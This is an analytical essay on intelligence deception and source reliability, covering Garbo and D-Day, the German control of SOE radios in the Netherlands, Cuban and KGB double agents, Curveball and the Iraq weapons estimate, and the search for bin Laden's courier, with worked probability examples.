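In 1941 Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism, offered three times to spy for the British, who turned him away each time. According to *Agent GARBO*, a history by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, he then told German intelligence in Madrid that he was a pro-Nazi official on his way to London. The Germans taught him secret writing and sent him off, but he went to Lisbon instead and made up reports, supposedly from England, using a guidebook and some library magazines. The Germans apparently saw nothing odd in his claim that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine".

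The British finally brought Pujol to London in April 1942 and gave him the code name Garbo. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow and a Welsh nationalist in Swansea. The two men wrote 315 letters to the Germans, averaging 2,000 words each.

In November 1942 one of the invented agents reported that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The report was true, and the ships were heading for the Allied landings in North Africa. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay and that his last reports were "magnificent". Some Israelis suspect that Ashraf Marwan's warning hours before the 1973 war was a similar trick.

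By 1944 the Germans were relying on Pujol to tell them about the coming invasion of France. The Allies had chosen Normandy but wanted the Germans to expect the main landing further north-east, around Calais. Pujol's network and other double agents described an army group under General George Patton waiting in Kent and Essex, with 11 divisions that did not exist.

MI5 also arranged for Pujol to warn the Germans at three in the morning on 6 June that troops were leaving for France. By then the invasion fleet was already off the coast, so the warning could do little harm. The German radio operator missed the appointment, and Pujol complained bitterly. On 9 June he sent a long message saying that Patton's army had not moved and that Normandy was a diversion from the real attack on Calais. MI5 says the Germans therefore kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions near Calais through July and August.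 In late July the Germans told Pujol that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

The Germans could not check Pujol's reports with other spies, because MI5 had captured or recruited their agents in Britain. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian who helped run this "Double Cross" system, later wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country", as MI5 quotes him. Pujol sent so much material that German intelligence in Spain stopped trying to get anyone else into Britain. By 1944 German aircraft could rarely photograph southern England, and the Allies had set out dummy landing craft and broadcast false radio traffic for the Germans to find. British codebreakers were reading German intelligence messages, so the British could see which stories Berlin believed. Bacon's *Second World War Deception* lists control of all the key channels and good feedback among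 seven reasons for the Allies' success.

Pujol's share of the success is harder to judge. Hitler had thought Calais the most likely landing site all along, which made the lie much easier to believe, and the dummies and the other double agents reinforced it. Without Pujol, the Germans would probably still have held some divisions back in June, but his message of 9 June may have decided how many and for how long. Britain's official history says that those divisions "really might have tipped the balance" in Normandy.

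### The value of a suspect source

Suppose an army may land at either of two equally likely sites. An honest source names the right site 90 per cent of the time, and a source controlled by the enemy always names the wrong one. The report is correct only if the source is both honest and right, so if *c* is the chance that the enemy controls the source, the defender's confidence in the named site should be 0.9 × (1 − *c*).

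If there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy controls the agent, the site he names is 81 per cent likely to be the right one, so his report is still very useful. At a 40 per cent chance of control, the likelihood falls to 54 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. At four ninths it is exactly 50 per cent, and the report is worthless. Above four ninths, the other site is more likely. If the chance of control is 60 per cent, for example, the named site is only 36 per cent likely to be the right one, and the defender should send his reserves to the other.

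Reading a source backwards is dangerous, though, because an enemy who guesses what the defender is doing can have the agent name the true site. If a controlled agent names each site half the time, the defender's confidence in the named site becomes 0.9 × (1 − *c*) + 0.5 × *c*. This never falls below 50 per cent, so the defender no longer has any reason to choose the other site.

A long record of accurate reports can be a reason to suspect that the enemy controls a source. An honest source who is right 90 per cent of the time has only about a 35 per cent chance of getting ten reports in a row right, while an enemy service can ensure that all ten are true. If an analyst initially sees a 10 per cent chance that a source is controlled, ten correct reports should raise that to about 24 per cent. Assuming a controlled source's next report would be false, the analyst's confidence in the next report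 should fall from 81 to 68 per cent.

This applies only to information the enemy can give away without harm. Suppose a report is so damaging to the enemy that a controlled source would deliver it one time in twenty, while an honest source would deliver it half the time. A single such report lowers the probability that the source is controlled from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. The CIA had wanted a report of this kind from Tolkachev before it would trust him.

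### German control of British agents in the Netherlands

On 6 March 1942 the Germans captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator working for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent British-trained saboteurs into occupied Europe. Hermann Giskes, an officer in German military intelligence, persuaded him to keep transmitting to London. SOE had taught its operators to put deliberate errors into their messages as a sign that they were free. Lauwers left his out, expecting SOE to notice, and later worked the letters of the word "caught" into his messages. SOE still sent the agents and weapons he asked for, and German soldiers were waiting where they landed.

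Giskes was soon running several captured radios, and he reported invented acts of sabotage to satisfy London. When SOE asked for an agent to come home, he reported that the agent had met with some misfortune. The Germans captured 54 of SOE's agents in this way, and all but four died.

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, noticed that the Dutch messages never contained coding mistakes, although frightened agents in hiding usually make plenty. He had a message sent that was too garbled for an ordinary agent to decode, and the reply showed that somebody had decoded it. In January 1943 he reported that nearly all the agents in the Netherlands were probably in German hands, but his superiors took months to act. Parts of this story come from Marks's own account, which he gave long afterwards and which reflects well on him. Even without his tests, the missing security checks should have been enough warning,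 because SOE had told its agents to leave them out if the Germans caught them.

The air force had its own evidence. Its crews reached the Dutch landing areas without trouble and then met heavy fire on the way home, losing 12 aircraft in less than a year. It stopped the flights after May 1943.

That autumn two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and John Ubbink, escaped to Switzerland and told the Dutch legation what was happening. Giskes used one of his radios to tell London that the two men had gone over to the Germans. SOE finally had witnesses from outside the radio links Giskes controlled, but the British judged them partly by his message. When the men reached England, the British locked them up until after the Normandy landings.

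The deception still caused harm after it ended. In September 1944 British airborne troops landed at Arnhem with orders not to work with the Dutch resistance, which could have given them the information and communications they badly needed.

### Cuba's double agents

On 6 June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence major posted to Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. He said that nearly every spy the CIA had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was working for Fidel Castro. *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, a newspaper column by Anderson and Van Atta, cited CIA sources who said he had supplied enough names and dates to be believed. The same sources said that false reports from these agents had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

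Cuba soon confirmed much of this. From 6 July Cuban television showed secretly filmed pictures of American diplomats leaving packages in the woods. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim*, ten self-described double agents then met reporters and displayed the radios and hollow rocks they said the CIA had given them. One said he had won a CIA medal. All ten said they had worked for Cuban intelligence before they met the CIA, so they had been dangles from the start.

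These people had obvious reasons to boast, and they based some of their other claims, including that the CIA had spread dengue fever, only on questions their American contacts had asked. But the film and the equipment support the main point. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012) cites a later book by a veteran CIA analyst, who put the number of Cuban double agents at four dozen over almost three decades.

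Having so many agents may have made the CIA more confident than it should have been. If two honest agents each name the right landing site 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, there is about a 99 per cent chance that they are right when they agree. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy controls both, that falls to 87 per cent. If 20 agents all named the same site, and there were the same 10 per cent chance that the enemy controlled them all, it would fall to about 52 per cent, because 20 honest agents would probably have disagreed at least once.

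A former American counterintelligence official doubted Aspillaga and thought he sounded "more like a cop" than an important intelligence officer. The official compared him to Anatoly Golitsyn, who defected from the KGB in 1961 and said that the Western services were full of Soviet moles.

### Nosenko and the fear of false defectors

Golitsyn had also warned the CIA that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, defected in early 1964. According to Edward Jay Epstein's *Deception*, Nosenko said he had been assigned to Lee Harvey Oswald's case in Moscow in 1959, and had reviewed the KGB's whole file on Oswald after President Kennedy's assassination. He told the CIA that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. The Soviet government would have wanted the US government to believe this whether or not it was true.

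Nosenko had lied about his rank, and parts of his story were inconsistent. The CIA held him without trial for more than three years, much of the time in a windowless concrete cell, and interrogated him repeatedly. He never confessed to being a Soviet plant. A CIA review in 1968 concluded that he was genuine, and the agency later compensated him and hired him as a consultant. Tennent Bagley, his first case officer, still argued decades later that the KGB had sent him.

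The lies were weak evidence against Nosenko, since a real defector also has reason to make himself sound important. His accurate information did little to help him. He had told the Americans about microphones in their Moscow embassy, and searchers found them, but doubters replied that Golitsyn had already given the KGB reason to consider them lost. A defector can't say anything to change the mind of an analyst who treats his false statements as lies and his true ones as information given away to make him believable.

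James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief until 1974, suspected nearly all Soviet volunteers in much this way. Alexander Orleans, writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2025), describes a 1971 study in which Burton Gerber, a CIA case officer, reviewed the sources Angleton had condemned and concluded that most had probably been genuine. Gerber also noticed that the KGB had not used its own staff officers as dangles in any of these cases, presumably for fear that they would really defect. The CIA's Soviet division came to treat this as a rule.

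### The KGB's feed after Ames

In June 1985 Aldrich Ames sold the KGB the names of more than a dozen Soviet officials who were spying for the United States. As these officials disappeared, the KGB had to keep the CIA from suspecting a traitor in its own ranks. In May 1987 Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB staff officer, approached the CIA's Moscow chief, Jack Downing, on the night train to Leningrad and offered to spy. Zhomov was a dangle, a false volunteer sent by the KGB. Burton Gerber of the CIA had concluded that the KGB never used its own staff officers as dangles. Orleans thinks Ames had probably told the KGB about this rule, since he had coached its officers on improving their dangles.

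Zhomov warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers to the CIA, and they appeared over the next few months. The KGB had sacrificed them to make him credible. To protect Zhomov, the CIA pretended to believe the false volunteers, who took up most of the Moscow station's time. He also supplied an accurate list of the agents the CIA had lost, but falsely claimed that skilful surveillance and American carelessness had given them away.

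The KGB chose a method of contact that minimized questions. Zhomov left papers in Downing's unlocked car on Friday nights, at times he chose, and never sat for a proper interview. He gave vague answers to hard questions and said he was saving his best secrets until he was safely in the West. In 1989 Sergey Papushin, a KGB defector who had known him, said that Zhomov was happily married, which contradicted what Zhomov had told the CIA about his reasons for spying. The CIA then offered to smuggle him out through Estonia in July 1990. He did not come, and American officers soon saw him openly working with the team following them.

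Zhomov's reports about dangles also apparently led the CIA to discard information from Sergey Fedorenko, a Russian academic who was not under KGB control. Ames was one of the few people in the CIA who objected.

Deutch (1995), then director of the CIA, admitted in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* that the agency had failed to tell its readers that some of their most sensitive reports came from other Soviet sources whom it knew or suspected the KGB controlled. That December, Risen reported in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies* that the CIA had sent out 35 reports from double agents without proper warning, and another 60 from sources it had some suspicions about. Three of the 95 went to the president, although Senator Arlen Specter had earlier put the number at 11.

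In the two-site example, an official who assumes a 10 per cent chance that the source is under enemy control will have 81 per cent confidence in the named site. If the officers who handle the source put that chance at 50 per cent, the right figure is 45 per cent. If their report leaves out this estimate, the official would bet heavily on the less likely site.

Some of the officers involved thought they had screened out the disinformation and were passing on only true material. But true reports can mislead if an enemy chooses which ones to release. The KGB could, for example, have handed over genuine papers about its most promising missile and nothing about ten projects that had run out of money. The damage assessment found that Moscow had wanted to look like a superpower with strong military research while its technology was declining.

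Specter said the reports might have cost the Pentagon billions of dollars in unnecessary weapons. The assessment found that their effects on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to measurable "only on the margin". The lower estimate is more plausible because the Pentagon rarely buys an aircraft because of one spy's reports, though the CIA also had good reason to prefer that estimate.

### How often deception succeeds

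In *Stratagem* (1969), the American researcher Barton Whaley tried to measure the effect of military deception. For more than a hundred battles fought between 1914 and 1968, he recorded whether the attacker had used deception and whether the defender was surprised. Surprise was much more common when the attacker had used deception, and attempts to deceive seldom failed completely.

The pattern is probably real, but the success rate is likely too high. Historians write about Normandy because the deception worked, while a false plan that the enemy never noticed may survive only as a folder in an archive. If half of 100 deceptions succeeded, and historians described nine in ten successes but only one in five failures, a researcher would find 45 successes and 10 failures, an apparent success rate of 82 per cent.

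It is also hard to separate the effect of deception from the effects of whatever accompanies it. An attacker with time to build dummy tanks also has time to hide his real tanks and train his troops, so he might have achieved surprise without the dummies. And someone who already knows that the defender was surprised may be more likely to classify an ambiguous troop movement as a trick. Whaley's counts are better evidence that defenders should expect deception than that any particular deception changed a battle.

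### Skilled analysts and independent channels

An analyst can catch a deceiver who makes mistakes. Marks did it from the messages alone, and German analysts had similar chances with Pujol. They might have asked why his best warnings kept arriving too late, or how he could send such a long message on 9 June without British direction-finders catching him. If they had concluded that he was under British control, they could have inferred that Normandy was the main attack.

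Agent handlers are often slow to look for such mistakes. Orleans quotes Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, on officers who refused to believe that an enemy controlled their sources, "particularly when promotions were involved". Services also lose their skill at detecting deception. In the early 1980s, the CIA set up a group of analysts to study foreign deception, but according to Bruce (2020), in *Countering Foreign Denial and Deception*, this work declined so badly that officials had to re-establish it in 1994 and 1995.

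A careful enemy may make no mistakes for an analyst to find. If a double agent's letter reads exactly as an honest agent's would, no analyst can tell from it who controls the agent. The victim then needs information from a channel the enemy does not control. Suppose aerial photographs indicate the right landing site 80 per cent of the time, whatever the enemy tells his agents to say. If a source with a 10 per cent chance of being under control names one site and the photographs indicate the other, confidence in the source's site falls from 81 to about 52 per cent. A single honest German spy in Kent could have done even more to expose the deception by reporting that Patton's camps were empty.

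Defectors such as Aspillaga and Papushin have often supplied this kind of check, because they can say which agents their old service controls. They are less help against a fabricator such as Curveball, an Iraqi whom no service controlled. An agency can also test a source by asking him to do something that a controlled agent would not be allowed to do. The CIA's offer to get Zhomov out of the Soviet Union was a good test of this kind, but he had already been misleading the agency for three years.

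## Curveball and the failed estimate of Iraq's weapons

Curveball was the American code name for Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in plants mounted on trucks and railway wagons, where UN inspectors would not find them. He said he had supervised one of these plants and had been there in 1998 when an accident killed twelve technicians. The CIA later concluded that he had made up his account, probably to win permanent asylum.

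According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the Germans passed Curveball's information to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent out almost 100 reports from him. The *Case Study* on Iraq by the WMD Commission (2005), a presidential inquiry led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, describes how DIA officers made no attempt to check the source. The officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought analysts would validate him by deciding whether they believed him. But analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible, not whether he had seen what he described.

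In the late 1990s the American agencies thought Iraq could have biological weapons, but in October 2002 they told Congress with "high confidence" that it had them. They wrote the estimate in about three weeks, at a senator's request. The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) states that within three to six months the mobile plants could probably make as much agent as Iraq had produced in all the years before the 1991 Gulf War. The agencies attributed the information about the plants to several sources without explaining that nearly all of it came from one man. The classified text began "We judge that", but the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), left those words out and presented the judgement as a fact.

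### The warnings about Curveball

Before the war only one American official met Curveball. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer working with the CIA attended a medical test meant to show whether Curveball had been near a biological agent. The test was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English. The Germans had told the Americans that he spoke no English, and had given this as a reason for refusing a meeting.

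By early 2001 the Germans were calling Curveball "out of control" and could not find him. That year two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures of the site he had described, Djerf al-Naddaf, showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly took. CIA analysts discounted this, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool satellite surveillance. In April 2002 another service, which still officially backed his reports, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

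The clearest warning came that autumn, when a German intelligence representative told the head of the CIA's European division over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be inventing things. The representative added that his service would deny this in public. The division head later identified himself as Tyler Drumheller. On 19 December one of his managers argued heatedly with the CIA's main analyst on Iraqi biological weapons, objecting that nobody had vetted Curveball and that he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany. The analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed and technically accurate, and won the argument. The next day the Germans again refused the CIA access to Curveball, but agreed that Washington could use his information publicly if it protected him. According to the National Security Archive, they would not certify the reports or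 release the original transcripts.

On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information. Drumheller says he cut the Curveball material from a draft of Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. He also says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and mentioned the problem to the director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin and Tenet do not remember any such warning. Two colleagues remembered Drumheller telling them around that time about his conversation with McLaughlin, which makes that part of his account more credible. The commission was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but found no evidence that anyone had passed them to Powell.

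Powell relied heavily on Curveball in his speech to the Security Council on 5 February, calling him an "eye witness" (White House, 2003). He displayed drawings of the plants and told the council that Iraq had at least seven of them and that three other sources had corroborated Curveball's account.

### Four sources and one story

The second source, another asylum seeker, had provided a single report and recanted it in October 2003. Another source came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group seeking to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that this man was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. A DIA official who knew about the warning attended the meetings where Powell's team checked the speech, but did not realise that the passage came from this source. The last source also supplied one report, and a foreign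 service would not tell the Americans who had originally provided it.

Several reports are much stronger evidence when their sources are independent. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that the mobile plants exist, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that each report is three times as likely if the plants exist as if they do not. Four independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, which raises them to about 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. If all four reports repeat one person's story, the analyst may multiply by 3 only once, which gives odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent.

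Curveball's hundred reports all came from one man, so they should have counted as roughly one report. The other three sources were apparently different people, but they could all have been wrong for the same reason. UN inspectors had searched for mobile plants in the 1990s, so an exile who wanted asylum or a war could have guessed that Western interviewers would welcome a story about them. If each source's account was therefore only 1.5 times as likely if the plants existed as if they did not, the four accounts together would raise the probability that they existed from 20 to about 56 per cent, which would have justified a search but not "high confidence".

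After the argument of 19 December, McLaughlin's assistant listed the reasons for believing Curveball, most of which were weak. Curveball had described fermenters in detail, but a chemical engineer could do that without having seen them on a truck. Satellite images showed some of the buildings he described, which meant at most that he knew the places. Inspectors had found Iraqi military papers on "mobile fermentation". These were better evidence, but they showed only that Iraqis had considered the idea.

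The assistant also wrote that American contractors had reproduced the design and that it worked. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert, later concluded that nobody had built a replica and only drawings existed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even a working replica would have proved only that such a plant was possible. Several allied services had also judged the core of Curveball's reporting reliable at a meeting in 2001, but they were assessing the same story.

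### Tubes, trucks and Iraq's record of hiding weapons

The agencies' main evidence on nuclear weapons came from aluminium tubes, not from Curveball. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets. The specialists had the better case, because the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

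The US Army's experts on conventional weapons sided with the CIA because they thought the tubes' specifications were too exact for rockets. They could have corrected this mistake without a spy by looking up the specifications of the Iraqi rocket, the Italian rocket it copied or comparable American ones, but they had not done so. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes, noticed that the Iraqis had made unusually little effort to hide the purchase.

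The Energy Department nevertheless accepted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, partly because of reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. Those reports came from forged documents. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that date was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognised the forgeries as soon as it examined them. The CIA had been able to get copies since October 2002, but did not check them properly until the IAEA did.

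The agencies based their claim that Iraq was again making chemical weapons mainly on satellite pictures of tanker trucks, of a type that had accompanied chemical shipments in the 1980s. Analysts saw more of these trucks from March 2002 and inferred that Iraq was moving newly made weapons. But American satellites began photographing many more sites that same month, so the analysts may have seen more trucks only because they had more pictures. The trucks could also have been carrying water or standing by to put out fires. The agencies still estimated a stockpile of 100 to 500 tons, much of it added in the previous year.

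Iraq's past made all this easier to believe. After the 1991 war, inspectors found that the country had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than almost anyone had thought. Iraq then hid its biological weapons programme for four years. The agencies had underestimated Iraq before and were determined not to do it again.

Curveball indirectly influenced the chemical estimate. A senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme, until the reports of mobile biological plants changed their minds. Without Curveball, the agencies would probably have said only that Iraq might have biological weapons, and they might have been more cautious about chemical ones. They would almost certainly have made the same mistake about the tubes.

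### What investigators found after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, found no mobile biological plants. Two captured trailers that the CIA had identified as probable plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological weapons at about the same time. It had not restarted its nuclear programme, and the tubes were most likely for rockets. The agencies had been right that Iraq was building missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed. The Arms Control Association quotes the commission's conclusion that the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons.

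Curveball's story collapsed when investigators talked to people who knew him. His office had fired him in 1995, the year he said it had begun the secret project. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall at Djerf al-Naddaf. The agency withdrew his reports that May. It found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had coached him.

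The Survey Group concluded that Saddam had given up the weapons to escape economic sanctions, but wanted Iran to think he might still have them. He hoped to resume work on them once the sanctions were gone. Perhaps six or seven senior officials knew of the decision, and some generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of this kind. Their absence was therefore a secret in the strict sense, and a spy among those few officials could have reported it, though the commission doubted that even such a report would have convinced Washington.

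### Sources who said the weapons were gone

Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes and carried out the order to destroy the stocks. After defecting to Jordan in 1995, he told UN officials that he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons and that no biological, nuclear or missile weapons remained either. American officials paid much more attention to what his defection revealed about Iraq's earlier lies, and Powell mentioned him in his speech only as the reason inspectors had found documents on nerve gas. Some caution was reasonable, because Kamil had also run the effort to deceive the inspectors. But he had far better access than Curveball, and there was no similar reason to think he was inventing a story to please his interviewers.

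Several other sources told the Americans before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons. One explained that Iraq could never admit this because it would be "tantamount to suicide in the Middle East". CIA officers tended to regard such reports as disinformation and did not pursue them.

In September 2002 a foreign service passed on a report that another senior Iraqi official had described Iraq as making and storing chemical weapons. When CIA officers interviewed him after the invasion, he denied saying this. Journalists later named him as Naji Sabri, the foreign minister. Drumheller said in 2006 that Sabri had told the Americans, through an intermediary, that Iraq had no active weapons programme, while Tenet said that the report had supported the agencies' view. The report is weak evidence for either side because the two men disagree about what it contained.

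UN inspectors provided a better check because they could enter buildings and take samples. They returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. The IAEA's inspectors soon concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his teams had found no evidence of mobile biological plants.

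When inspectors found suspected chemical bunkers empty, Powell said the Iraqis had cleaned them out in advance. He also asked how anyone could find 18 trucks among the thousands on Iraq's roads. Powell could have been right on both points, and Iraq had deceived inspectors before. But if officials expect inspectors to find nothing whether or not the weapons exist, the inspections cannot change their minds.

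Suppose an official starts out 90 per cent sure that Iraq has large stocks and active factories. If a three-month search would have a 30 per cent chance of missing them, finding nothing should lower his confidence to about 73 per cent. If he thinks Iraq hides things so well that the search would have a 90 per cent chance of missing them, his confidence should fall only to 89 per cent. The agencies should have asked whether Iraq could hide hundreds of tons of chemicals, several factories and their workers that well.

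The inspectors could also have tested Powell's new claims. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2004) thought the mobile plants might be real or might be "exaggerations from defectors eager to prove their worth", and suggested that the inspectors could investigate the secret facilities Powell had described. RFE/RL reported that China, Russia and France also asked for more time for inspections. The invasion began less than two weeks after Blix's March report.

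### Overconfidence and political pressure

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure for the CIA, argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the agencies' main inference was plausible but that they were far too confident in it. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors, and it was hard to see why he would accept years of sanctions if he had nothing to protect. Jervis thought that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but would probably not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. The State Department's dissent supports him, since its analysts found the nuclear evidence inadequate but did not dispute that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

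The commission largely agreed. It found that in twelve years the agencies had not produced a single paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. It also found no case in which an analyst had changed a judgement because of political pressure.

Critics thought this let the Bush administration off too lightly. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the commission as admitting it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments". Paul Pillar, the former senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He thought analysts had sensed which conclusions were welcome, though nobody ordered them to change a word. If so, their denials that they had given in to pressure are weak evidence,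 because people may not notice this kind of influence. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

Pressure for war cannot fully explain the failed estimate. The agencies began raising their estimate of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, before George W. Bush took office, and intelligence services in other countries also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. But pressure helps to explain why the agencies were so slow to correct themselves. After the invasion, the CIA forced two analysts out of its weapons analysis centre. Both had pressed the agency to admit its mistakes.

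The day before Powell's speech, the officer who had met Curveball warned a CIA official about relying on him. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, the official replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". If the official was right, Curveball was decisive for a passage in Powell's speech but not for the invasion.

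## How Osama bin Laden was located in Abbottabad

Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, escaped from Afghanistan at the end of 2001, and for almost nine years American intelligence did not know where he was. Analysts could reason about the kind of house he would want, but they could not deduce that he would choose a particular one in Abbottabad, a Pakistani garrison town. In October 2003, before the house was built, the CIA asked two prisoners whether al-Qaeda used Abbottabad as a refuge, and both said they knew nothing about it.

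The CIA had found another al-Qaeda leader, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, through a single agent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's study of the CIA's detention programme, published in December 2014, calls him Asset X. In 2001 he offered to look for Mohammed through a contact, but headquarters refused the payment his case officer recommended, and he stopped working for the CIA. When he came back in 2002, his new case officer's cables went to an office where nobody read them. The officer was about to drop him when a visiting colleague overheard and recognised the names Asset X had been mentioning. In early 2003 Asset X met Mohammed and sent his handler a text message, and Pakistani authorities captured Mohammed on 1 March. By the official account, the CIA never had an agent like this near bin Laden, so it had to find someone who would unknowingly lead it to him.

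### The search for the courier

CIA officers realized early that bin Laden, who was in hiding and did not use a telephone, needed someone to carry his letters. They looked for his helpers but could not identify them by deduction alone.

From November 2001 the CIA was monitoring the phone of a man who called himself Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. In 2002 his number appeared in a captured address book, and his phone was in contact with bin Laden's family. That June a prisoner held by another government said that al-Kuwaiti often travelled to see bin Laden. Al-Kuwaiti stopped using the phone the same year, and the CIA lost track of him.

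In January 2004 authorities in Iraqi Kurdistan captured Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative. He told the CIA that al-Kuwaiti was bin Laden's "closest assistant", and guessed that bin Laden was living with a family in a house somewhere in Pakistan, with one or two guards. Ghul thought the house was probably near Peshawar, but it was in Abbottabad. He was right that bin Laden was not living apart from others. Bin Laden shared the house with two other families, one of them al-Kuwaiti's, according to The Commercial Dispatch.

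Two prisoners who outranked Ghul contradicted him. Mohammed said that al-Kuwaiti had retired in 2002, and Abu Faraj al-Libi swore that he had never heard of him. By 2007 CIA analysts had concluded that both men were protecting al-Kuwaiti. Mohammed's answer was weak evidence of this, because he would have said the same if it were true. Abu Faraj's denial was more revealing, because other prisoners had said that al-Kuwaiti worked for him, and he had little reason to deny knowing someone unimportant. He also named a different courier, whom he had apparently invented.

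The CIA found al-Kuwaiti's real identity partly by rereading its own files. In 2002 a prisoner in foreign custody had supplied part of a name, but it belonged to al-Kuwaiti's brother, and the prisoner thought al-Kuwaiti was dead. Intercepts, a clandestine source and other prisoners later showed that the dead man was the brother. In November 2007 analysts went back to the 2002 interviews and called them "the breakthrough". They were still confusing the brothers' names, but the name they had was enough to trace the family. Analysts might have found the clue sooner with better reasoning, though it seemed to lead to a dead man until the new reports arrived.

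In 2009 the CIA compared recordings from al-Kuwaiti's old telephone with the voice of a man whose calls it was intercepting in Pakistan, and judged that they were probably the same person. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that the man later told someone on the telephone that he was "with the same people as before". In August 2010 people working for the CIA followed his car to a walled compound in Abbottabad. The CIA could not have found the compound by analysing its files further, but it needed its earlier analysis to know whose car to follow.

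### The dispute over detainee evidence

Days after the raid that killed bin Laden, the CIA's director told Congress that prisoners in the agency's custody had provided the "tipoff" about the couriers. The CIA had subjected many of these prisoners to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, which makes a person feel he is drowning. The search therefore became a test case for whether torture works.

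The Senate committee concluded that the CIA's account was wrong. The agency was already looking for al-Kuwaiti in 2002, before any prisoner in its custody had mentioned him. Ghul gave his description before the CIA used the harsh techniques on him, and one officer recalled that he "sang like a tweetie bird". The CIA had given Congress a chart of twelve prisoners who linked al-Kuwaiti to bin Laden, nine of whom had undergone the techniques. Five of the nine had talked about al-Kuwaiti beforehand. Of the other four, the CIA thought three had made up their information to mislead it, and the fourth only speculated, three years after he was waterboarded.

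The CIA's reply, *Information on the Courier that Led to the UBL Operation* (2014; UBL is the agency's abbreviation for bin Laden), argued that the reports from 2002 did not distinguish al-Kuwaiti from many others who had known bin Laden before the September 2001 attacks. It said that Ammar al-Baluchi, after harsh interrogation in 2003, was the first prisoner to reveal that al-Kuwaiti carried bin Laden's messages. The agency also said that nobody can know whether it would have obtained the same information without such interrogation.

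The CIA has a point about the early reports, because a name on a long list of associates is a weak lead. But al-Baluchi is a poor witness for its case. In May 2003 he admitted making things up during the previous day's interrogation, and in January 2004 he said al-Kuwaiti had never been a courier. Ghul gave a clearer account that same month, before the harsh techniques began. Since the CIA did not identify al-Kuwaiti until 2007, waiting eight months for Ghul would probably have made little difference. The CIA says Ghul reported that al-Kuwaiti had delivered a letter from bin Laden in late 2003 only after the techniques began, but the committee, citing a 2007 CIA report, says he did so before.

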